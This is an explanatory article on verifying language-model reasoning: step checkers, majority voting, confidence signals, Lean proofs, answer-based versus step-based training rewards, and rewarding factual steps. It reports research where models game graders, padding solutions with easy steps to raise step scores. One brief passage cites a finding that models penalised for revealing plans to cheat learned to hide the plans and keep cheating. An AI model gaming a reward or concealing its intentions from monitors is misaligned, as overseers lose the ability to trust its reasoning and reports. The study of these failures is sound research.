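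An evaluation that gives its checker the answer can therefore make the checker look better at reasoning than it is. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing without the answer, reporting chains with right and wrong answers separately, and measuring whether the checker locates the first error as well as whether it detects one. When the checkers had the answer, they missed 16.5% of flawed chains, down from 38.3%, but they flagged a step after the true first error in 34.7%, up from 20.9%. The models may have been working backwards from the conclusion, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

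Researchers still often give the answer to the model that is checking the reasoning. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a reference solution in its prompt when it located errors in maths solutions. This is a sensible way to label data if the reference is right, but the results may not carry over to new problems, where no reference solution is available.

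The missed errors may matter less than the overall rates suggest. Of the 24 chains with right answers and hidden errors, only two had answers that depended on the error. Without the answer, the checkers flagged those two about 88% of the time and the other 22 only 45% to 57% of the time, depending on the kind of error. Two chains are too few to show that serious errors are easier to catch, but a larger collection of right answers that depend on errors could test this.

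### Agreement among many chains

A user without a step checker can use self-consistency, a method in which the same model writes many chains for one question and software picks the most common answer. This works well when the right answers match and the wrong ones vary. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over dozens of other numbers, the right answer will almost always be the most common.

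The vote fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, and more samples then make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose each chain has a 40% chance of being right and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A majority of 11 chains is right only about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "no" in most of its attempts at the question about the Argentine salt flat, so a majority vote among those attempts would also have returned "no". Asking several different models helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

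Agreement between chains is evidence that the answer is right, but only weak evidence that the steps are. Twenty chains may reach the same right number after testing the same three cases and guessing the same pattern, and a checker would have to read them to notice that none contains a proof. Disagreement is often more informative. If one chain gives 2018 and another gives 2019 for the same event, at least one is wrong, and the first step where they differ is a good place to start looking for the error.

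### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its text. The simplest sign is the probability the model gives its answer. If wrong answers usually have lower probabilities than right ones, a program can flag low-probability answers as doubtful without any information about the subject.

Written reasoning can hide this cue. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested small open models with and without chains. They measured the cue with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. These are results on MMLU, the collection of academic questions:

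| Model | Accuracy without → with a chain | AUROC without → with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.8% → 91.6% | 80.0% → 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.6% → 77.4% | 71.8% → 64.2% |

Reasoning made the models right more often, but it also made their remaining mistakes harder to spot. In one example, a model said that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer, though it is closest in early January. A detector gave this answer a high hallucination score when the model answered without a chain of thought, but only an average score when the model reached it after several orderly steps about the Earth's orbit.

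After a chain of thought, the models assigned wrong answers nearly as much probability as right ones. AUROC may also have fallen partly because reasoning corrected the mistakes that were easiest to detect and left those that were harder to detect. The tradeoff is still good for most users, since Llama's error rate fell from about 19% to about 8%, but it is worse for those who rely on a confidence score to decide which answers to check.

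Cheng and colleagues found that detectors based on agreement between repeated answers were more robust than those based on internal activity or on asking the model how sure it was. Agreement-based detectors are also easier to use, because a company that sells access to a model may not let customers see its internal activity.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, combined the two approaches. They let a model finish its chain, then added small random changes to its internal state just before it wrote the answer. If the answer *a* becomes *ã* after a random change δ, its stability is

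$$\alpha = P_{\delta}(\tilde{a} \text{ agrees with } a)$$

The idea is that random changes like these often flip a hallucinated answer but usually leave a true one intact. The method uses the flips to train a small add-on that rearranges the model's internal representation of an answer, so that a detector can separate stable answers from unstable ones. Once trained, the add-on needs no further random changes. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised the detection score to 86.64%, a 19.79% improvement over the unmodified representation.

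Stability has the same weakness as voting. A model that has firmly learned a false fact should give a stable wrong answer. The method's theoretical error bound includes a term for cases where stability doesn't match truth.

Internal signals can also change over the course of a chain. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had models read 1,000 stories that expressed a concept, such as certainty, and 1,000 that expressed its opposite. They used the difference between the average internal activity for the two groups as a direction representing the concept. They then tracked two such directions while Qwen3-8B worked on science questions and maths problems. The model's internal activity shifted sharply towards confidence near the end of chains that reached right answers, but stayed uncertain in chains that reached wrong ones.

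This may be compatible with the finding that models are confident in wrong answers after reasoning, though the two seem to conflict. That finding is based on the probability of the answer itself, and this one on activity while the model was still writing the chain, so a model could be uncertain during its steps and still give its final answer a high probability. Difficulty may also explain some of the pattern, since hard questions produce both uncertainty and mistakes. These results are also averages over many chains, so they don't show which step in a particular chain is wrong.

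### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check every step without estimating anything. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. Its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or assume an extra axiom, so a proof counts as complete only if it does neither. A model therefore can't complete a proof with a lucky guess, errors that cancel out, or a general rule inferred from a few values.

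The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows what this kind of checking can provide. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009. It concerns polynomials that take *n* yes/no inputs and return a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the result varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The minimum influence depends on the polynomial's degree, *d*, and not on the number of inputs. One consequence is that, for yes/no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

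In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, found with an internal Claude model, that some input has an influence of at least about 1/*d*⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it.

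The experts' reading matters because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code, not that the statement and its definitions express the conjecture. Suppose the code had allowed the influence to shrink with *n* instead of *d*. That version is easy to prove, because the influences of all the inputs must together account for the variation, so at least one of the *n* inputs must account for at least 1/*n* of it. Lean would accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be open.

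Checking that a formal proof's statement is the intended one is far less work than reading the whole proof. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean code for the November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that expert review alone can't keep up with such output, and that formal proofs leave people only the statement to check.

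People may still want to know why a result is true, which a Lean certificate may not explain. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some had Lean certificates, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. The certificate gave Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, a reason to believe the theorem, but she found much of the written proof unclear even though she had worked towards the conjecture for years.

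Even a faithful formal statement can differ from the question people wanted answered, and Lean can't detect that mismatch. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that the flow can become infinitely fast if a specially designed outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of the problem without an outside force, and that other mathematicians have shown the method can't work in that case.

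### When the formal proof is a different proof

AI-generated proofs often come in two forms, a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why the paper can be wrong even when the code passes.

Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claimed that both factors were nonnegative. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). At *x* = 0, the faulty version gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, so the code passed as a valid proof even though the written proof was wrong.

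The same thing happened with a correct proof in another test, where the model replaced a sound argument about matrices with a more direct one. This happens because the software keeps revising the code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, without checking whether the code follows the original steps. If the original contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The researchers argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but can't replace a review of the written proof. They don't claim that the written proof is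 wrong.

A separate formal proof can confirm a chain of thought's conclusion, as an answer key would, but the chain may still have reached that conclusion through faulty reasoning. To check the chain itself, the formal version has to follow its steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) tries to do this by breaking a proof into small inferences and checking them separately. A Lean result is evidence about a step only if the formal claim matches the step, so someone or something still has to judge the translation.

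Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can do this reliably for every mathematical text, because settling what an ambiguous passage means can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and many passages are easy to translate. In their study, GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to point out each mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. The researchers still had to check its findings by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

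Formal checking is also much less useful for facts about the world. A person could write in Lean that the tibial nerve lifts the foot, add that this patient can't lift the foot, and derive that the tibial nerve is probably damaged. Lean would accept the derivation, because the person entered the false claim about the nerve as an assumption.

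## Does rewarding right answers teach sound reasoning?

Developers can use a step checker after training, and also during it to reward a model for sound steps. A simpler method, which DeepSeek used for R1, rewards only the right answer. Since flawed chains of thought also reach right answers, this method could teach bad reasoning along with good.

### Rewarding only the answer

Outcome supervision is training that rewards only the final answer. The model writes several chains for a question with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that chains with rewards above the group's average become more likely and chains with rewards below it become less likely.

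DeepSeek's version is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If chain *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

The sign of the advantage decides whether the chain becomes more or less likely, and its size decides by how much. Suppose a model writes four chains for the sum of the solutions of *x*² = 2*x*, which is 2:

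| Chain | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorises to *x*(*x* − 2) = 0, finds 0 and 2, adds them | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Divides both sides by *x*, finds only 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Factorises wrongly to *x*(*x* + 2) = 0, finds 0 and −2, adds them | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Factorises to *x*(*x* − 2) = 0, finds 0 and 2, multiplies them | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The second chain divides by *x* and so loses a solution, but it gets the same reward as the first chain, which is sound. The fourth chain factorises correctly and makes a mistake only at the end, yet training makes the whole chain less likely, including the correct factorisation.

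Over many questions, some of this unfairness averages out. Correct factorising will appear in more successful chains than failed ones, while dividing by *x* will fail whenever the lost solution matters. But the model can learn only from questions where its chains receive different rewards. If all four answers had been right, every chain's reward would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing about which chains were sound.

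### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision is training that scores the steps as well as the answer. It would penalise the second chain at the division and give the fourth chain credit for factorising. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes feedback on each step as the method's main attraction, because it can correct a mistake in the middle of a chain that still ends in the right answer.

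The scores usually come from a process reward model, a step checker that gives only scores. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which uses the question and the whole solution to predict the probability that the final answer is right.

Training an outcome reward model requires only an answer key, but training a process reward model requires a label for every step, which is expensive to get from people. For its largest early collection of these labels, OpenAI gathered more than a million and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions. Labellers first had to pass a test of 30 problems.

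Software can label steps more cheaply by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and scoring the step by how often those attempts reach the right answer. But this brings back the original problem, because dividing by *x* would score well on the question above. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model on the key points that its successful chains have in common. This also needs no human labels for the steps, but those key points could include a popular shortcut.

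A process reward model can also make mistakes, and a model in training may learn to exploit them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that learned step scores bring back this weakness, which checking answers with a program had removed.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned from rewards for right answers. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which the researchers counted as process supervision because it taught every step. Each version then answered every question by majority vote among 96 chains.

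The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also measured how often a solution with a right answer contained an incorrect step, by having two people check 200 such solutions for each model.

| Training | Method for choosing the solution | Wrong answers | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
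| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions were almost equally accurate, but the one that learned from answers more often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

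The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the two readers often disagreed. If an error counts only when both readers marked it, the flawed share is 7.9% for the version trained on answers and 4.8% for the other. If one reader is enough, the shares are 31.7% and 18.0%.

The fourth row of the table is more surprising. Its outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, but using it to give rewards led to far fewer flawed chains than using the answer key. Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a good step was easier for the network than working out the answer. A grader trained on answers can therefore end up checking steps, at least in mathematics, where bad steps usually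 lead to wrong answers.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and the 800,000 labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained only the reward models, though their paper is often cited as evidence for training models on their steps. A fixed version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The process reward model's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions to each, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

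The comparison between the two large reward models was unfair because they had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with the large process reward model replacing human labellers. Labelling each step still worked best, followed by labelling each whole solution as sound or flawed, then labelling it by its final answer. The researchers attributed the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which are marked correct when only the answer is checked.

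This shows that step labels help a grader find right answers. It leaves open whether a model trained on the grader's scores would write sounder chains, because the researchers chose not to train a model this way and checked only the answers of the chosen solutions.

### Why answer rewards might be enough

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers already favours sound chains, because sound chains succeed more often. Let *p* be the share of a model's chains that are sound, α the probability that a sound chain reaches the right answer, and β the same probability for a flawed chain. The average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages under GRPO are

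$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so each round of training should raise the share of sound chains. The theorem also assumes a large group of chains that includes both right and wrong answers.

Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.42, and the average normalized advantage is about +0.97 for a sound chain and −0.24 for a flawed one. A flawed chain that reaches the right answer by luck is still rewarded, but flawed chains fail more often than sound ones.

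The condition usually holds in mathematics, but the margin varies widely. In the olympiad problems that Guo and colleagues graded, every sound chain had the right answer, but so did 67% of the flawed ones. If the proportions were the same for a single question, the average advantage of a sound chain would be about 0.5, or about 1.2 if flawed chains succeeded only 2% of the time. A faulty answer key can reverse the condition, because a sound chain then gets no reward and only a flawed one can match the key.

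To test the idea, Wen and colleagues needed to count sound chains as well as right answers. Pass@*K* counts only right answers, so they defined a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, which requires at least one of *K* attempts to have both a right answer and a correct chain. If a model makes *G* attempts and *D* of them meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

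The fraction is the chance that *K* attempts drawn from the *G* include no success. In the example with four chains, two have the right answer but only one of those is sound, so pass@2 is 83% and CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

The choice of measure matters in a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that a model without this training often catches up with the trained version if both get enough attempts. They concluded that training makes existing good chains more frequent without adding new abilities. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained on 17,000 maths problems with rewards for right answers. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the untrained model again caught up on pass@*K*, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@*K* up to 1,024 attempts.

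Many of the untrained model's extra successes were lucky. One question was about a rhombus whose corners lie on a curve. The untrained model assumed the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still got the right answer, 480.

The advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and there was none on a set that included many physics questions. A different maths model, trained to imitate a reasoning model before reinforcement learning, also gained no clear advantage at large *K*. The researchers suspect that imitation had already taught it most of what answer rewards could teach.

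There were too many chains for people to read, so a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters judged each one three times. The researchers reported results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times, and they checked some difficult cases by hand. They acknowledge that the improvement could mean the trained model writes more chains in which this judge can't find a mistake.

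They found further support when they trained new copies of the untrained model to imitate chains from different stages of DAPO training. Copies trained on later chains got more AIME problems right, and the copy trained on the latest chains nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B on a single attempt. This test doesn't depend on the judge, but it measures only right answers, so it shows that later chains were more useful for training and doesn't directly show that their reasoning was sound.

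### Shortcuts that keep working

The theorem groups all flawed chains together, but some flaws succeed much more often than others. A kind of chain becomes more likely if its success rate is above the model's average. In the example with an average reward of 0.42, a shortcut that works 80% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.77, even though the average for all flawed chains is negative. If a shortcut always works on the training questions, as recalling a memorised answer might, its average advantage never becomes negative.

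Wen and colleagues' own training run fits this. After 400 rounds, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but on these questions the median share of right answers with correct chains was only about 0.7. Nearly all answers now earned the same reward, so checking answers could do little to correct the remaining flawed chains. Wen and colleagues also suspect that rewarding flawed chains explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without examples to imitate, mixed languages and wrote chains that were hard to read.

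*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tests a remedy that scores the written solution instead of checking only the final answer. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric, or marking scheme, for each training problem. A rubric might require checking that a division is allowed, or proving a general rule instead of testing a few cases. They then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics, and used its scores as the reward for Qwen3-4B.

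The researchers compared the result with the same model trained for 200 rounds on right answers alone. They reported "verified" pass@1024, which requires a right answer with a chain that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, verified pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 problems to about 19. Ordinary pass@1024 remained higher than the verified figure, but the gap shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points.

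The kinds of flaw in solutions with right answers also changed:

| Flaw | Answer rewards | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps, in which the right result appears without a working derivation, fell by 71%. Irrelevant errors became more common, which the researchers attribute to solutions being longer and having more steps that can go wrong. Most readers are better off with this change, since an irrelevant error leaves the argument for the answer intact.

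Of the solutions with right answers that the rubric scorer gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed, so the model in training could earn full marks for some bad arguments. The scorer was still better than a general process reward model at detecting flawed solutions with right answers, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.38.

The result is harder to interpret because Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the small scorer, and judged the final solutions. Human checks found that its judgements agreed well with experts' and did not favour the rubric-trained model. But the rubrics, unlike the answer key, also gave a small model guidance from a much stronger one. Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini as a direct grader without rubrics, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of a stronger model's guidance.

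### When a model learns to please the grader

A developer could instead keep the answer reward and add step scores to it. When Ye and colleagues tried this with GRPO, accuracy was lower than with the answer reward alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five maths tests fell from 49.9% to 47.3%, and a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 23.6% to 15.7%. The Qwen model's solutions grew longer and more repetitive, because padding them with easy steps raised the average step score.

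Their alternative, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), uses step scores only to choose which chains to train on. The model writes more chains than it needs, and PROF separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. It keeps the chains with right answers that have the best average step scores. One version also keeps the chains with wrong answers that have the worst step scores, while another picks from the wrong answers at random. PROF balances the two groups as far as possible and then applies the usual answer reward. Padding still affects which chains are kept, but it no longer earns reward directly, and the filter penalises solutions with too many steps.

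PROF raised the Qwen model's average accuracy to 51.7%. Claude labeled the reasoning as flawed in 6% of the Qwen model's right answers, compared with 8% after training on answers alone. Both gains are small, and PROF needs extra computation to generate and score the chains it discards.

The filter is also only modestly selective. In a test on chains from the untrained model, it discarded half of the chains with right answers, including 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones.

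*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalizing chains that revealed a plan to cheat could lead a model to hide the plan and keep cheating.

### Proofs and planted mistakes

Proof questions have no final answer to reward. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained one model to grade whole proofs and used its grades to train another to write proofs. DeepSeek also checked whether the flaws the grader reported were real.

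The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work, and it received a higher reward for pointing out a flaw in its proof than for presenting a faulty proof as complete. It could then look for gaps and repair them before finishing. With a large amount of computation, it reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. The method still depends on the grader, since a faulty proof that the grader accepts receives a full reward.

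In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) changed the training material but kept the reward for right answers. They began some solutions with a planted error, such as a dropped term or a misapplied rule, and had Qwen3-4B continue from there. The model was rewarded only if it reached the right answer despite the error.

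On 100 new problems that began with a planted error, the model then got 24% right, compared with 19% for a version trained without planted errors and 20% for the untrained model. On ordinary problems, both trained versions got 41%. The figures for problems with planted errors each have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be chance. Rewarding only the answer also gives the model the same credit whether it found and corrected the error or ignored the bad step and started again. Amjith and colleagues briefly tried using a language model to give partial credit for good steps, but accuracy was lower than with the simple answer check (31% compared with 34%).

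### When both sides are right

Wen and colleagues compare a model rewarded for right answers with the same model before training, while Mang and colleagues compare such a model with one trained on a better signal. Rewarding right answers can improve a model's reasoning and still leave many flaws that training with a good grader of steps would remove.

The figures from Ye and colleagues show both effects. Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26.28% of the right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, 8% after training that rewarded answers alone, and 6% with PROF. The first figure comes from a different sample of problems, so the drop from 26% to 8% is only a rough estimate. Other evidence is less favourable to answer rewards. When Uesato and colleagues used them to train a model that had already learned to imitate worked solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the share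 of right answers with flawed reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

Rewarding final answers should work best when the answer key is reliable, guessing rarely succeeds, and the questions vary enough that every common shortcut fails on some of them. For example, a developer could add a version of the *x*² = 2*x* problem that asks how many solutions there are. Dividing by *x* would then give the wrong answer, because it misses the solution *x* = 0. Scoring each step matters more when a shortcut works on nearly every training question, or when people need to use the argument itself.

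Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics is a favourable case, because mistakes in the steps usually spoil the answer. On many factual questions, mistakes are less likely to do so. On the question about Leonardo and Pollock, the chain with the wrong century reaches "no" as reliably as the one with the correct date. Both chains earn the same reward, so training on that question does not teach the model to prefer the true date.

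## How can models be trained to state true facts as they reason?

To teach a model the right century for Leonardo, a developer has to reward a correct date as well as a correct answer. They need a source to check the date against, and must make sure the model can't get the same reward more easily, for example by leaving dates out. They must also decide how much to reward "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

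Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false claims to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has rarely or never seen. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

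The second stage of training could teach a model to avoid these errors by declining to answer, but the usual grading doesn't reward doing so. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, so it beats declining to answer. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" is better because it still scores 0. With a penalty below 0.25 points, guessing would still score higher on average.

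Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*:

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 20% guess | Expected score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
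| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The paper recommends that the main benchmarks adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

One reply is that a penalty helps only if the model can tell its doubtful answers from its good ones. A model that has firmly learned the wrong nerve for lifting the foot will give that answer at any threshold. Another is that rewarding guesses doesn't always increase errors. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rewards only for right answers. After training, the model never declined to answer, but it also answered more questions correctly, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% on one test. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) penalised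 wrong answers and refusals equally, and the same model's wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3% on average over four tests. The effect on errors therefore depends on how much the model's accuracy improves while it learns to guess.

### False claims behind right answers

Better grading of final answers would not remove another source of false claims. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a chain that says Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and ends with the right answer, "Mount Everest". Training that grades only the final answer makes the whole chain more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

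To find out whether models learn such claims, they trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO, the method that compares each chain's reward with its group's average. They used 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and the same number from QuALITY, a reading test on stories and articles that the models had studied beforehand. GPT-4.1-mini then picked false claims out of chains that had reached right answers, checking them against the QuALITY texts or web sources. It turned each claim into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim and three plausible alternatives as the options. The researchers put these questions to versions of the model saved during training. For a false claim *h*, they calculated

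$$m(h) = \text{average recall of } h \text{ after the training update} - \text{recall of } h \text{ just before it}$$

where recall means choosing the false claim. It rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false claims from chains on questions that the models never trained on, it rose by only 0.17 points.

Right answers with false reasoning are part of the problem, since every rewarded claim in this comparison came from a chain with a right answer. Depending on the model and the question set, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the chains contained such a claim.

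On TriviaQA, the models learned claims they had retracted almost as strongly as claims they had not (about 3.8 points against 3.9). A reader knows to ignore a retracted claim, but training still reinforces its words. The effect was also stronger on harder questions, perhaps because GRPO gives a rare success a larger advantage. In a group of eight chains, the advantage of a correct chain is about 2.6 if it is the only correct one and about 0.4 if seven are correct.

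In the multiple-choice test, the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. After training on the false claim, the models chose it 7.23 points less often, and the probability that they would write the claim freely rose. The test doesn't show that a model would choose the false claim over the truth, because the true fact was not among the options. The control compares questions used in training with questions left out, so it doesn't fully establish whether the reward for the answer is responsible. A comparison with false claims from wrong-answer chains on the same questions would show this more directly.

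### Checking each step against a source

If false steps earn rewards because nobody checks them, an obvious remedy is to check them. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, did this with questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. A small checking model, HHEM-2.1, gave each sentence of the chain 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a chain with *N* sentences was

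$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where *R*answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *z*ⱼ is the *j*th sentence.

This would give the two Leonardo chains different rewards. Suppose the passages give both painters' dates but don't mention whether one trained the other. The chain with the right century scores 1, 1 and 0 for its three sentences, for a total reward of about 1.67. The chain with the wrong century scores −1, 1 and 0, for a total of 1. The method also adjusts the training signal within a chain, making contradicted sentences less likely even if the chain did well overall, and supported sentences more likely even if it did badly.

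Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems. These are the scores before and after, where higher is better:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

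Checking facts accounts for only part of this improvement. The maths problems had ordinary rewards for right answers, which probably explain much of the gain on MATH-500. On HaluEval-QA, a model has to pick the true answer from two candidates, so guessing should score 50%. All three models started below that, which suggests some of their gain came from learning how to take the test. However, the full method beat ordinary GRPO on the same training data. Using 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 lowered maths accuracy and did not improve factuality further.

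*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithRL, a stricter method for small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied passage. If the answer is wrong, the whole chain gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each sentence gets 1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it doesn't. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL also cuts the chain there and has the model continue again from the supported part, so that training can compare two continuations of the same beginning.

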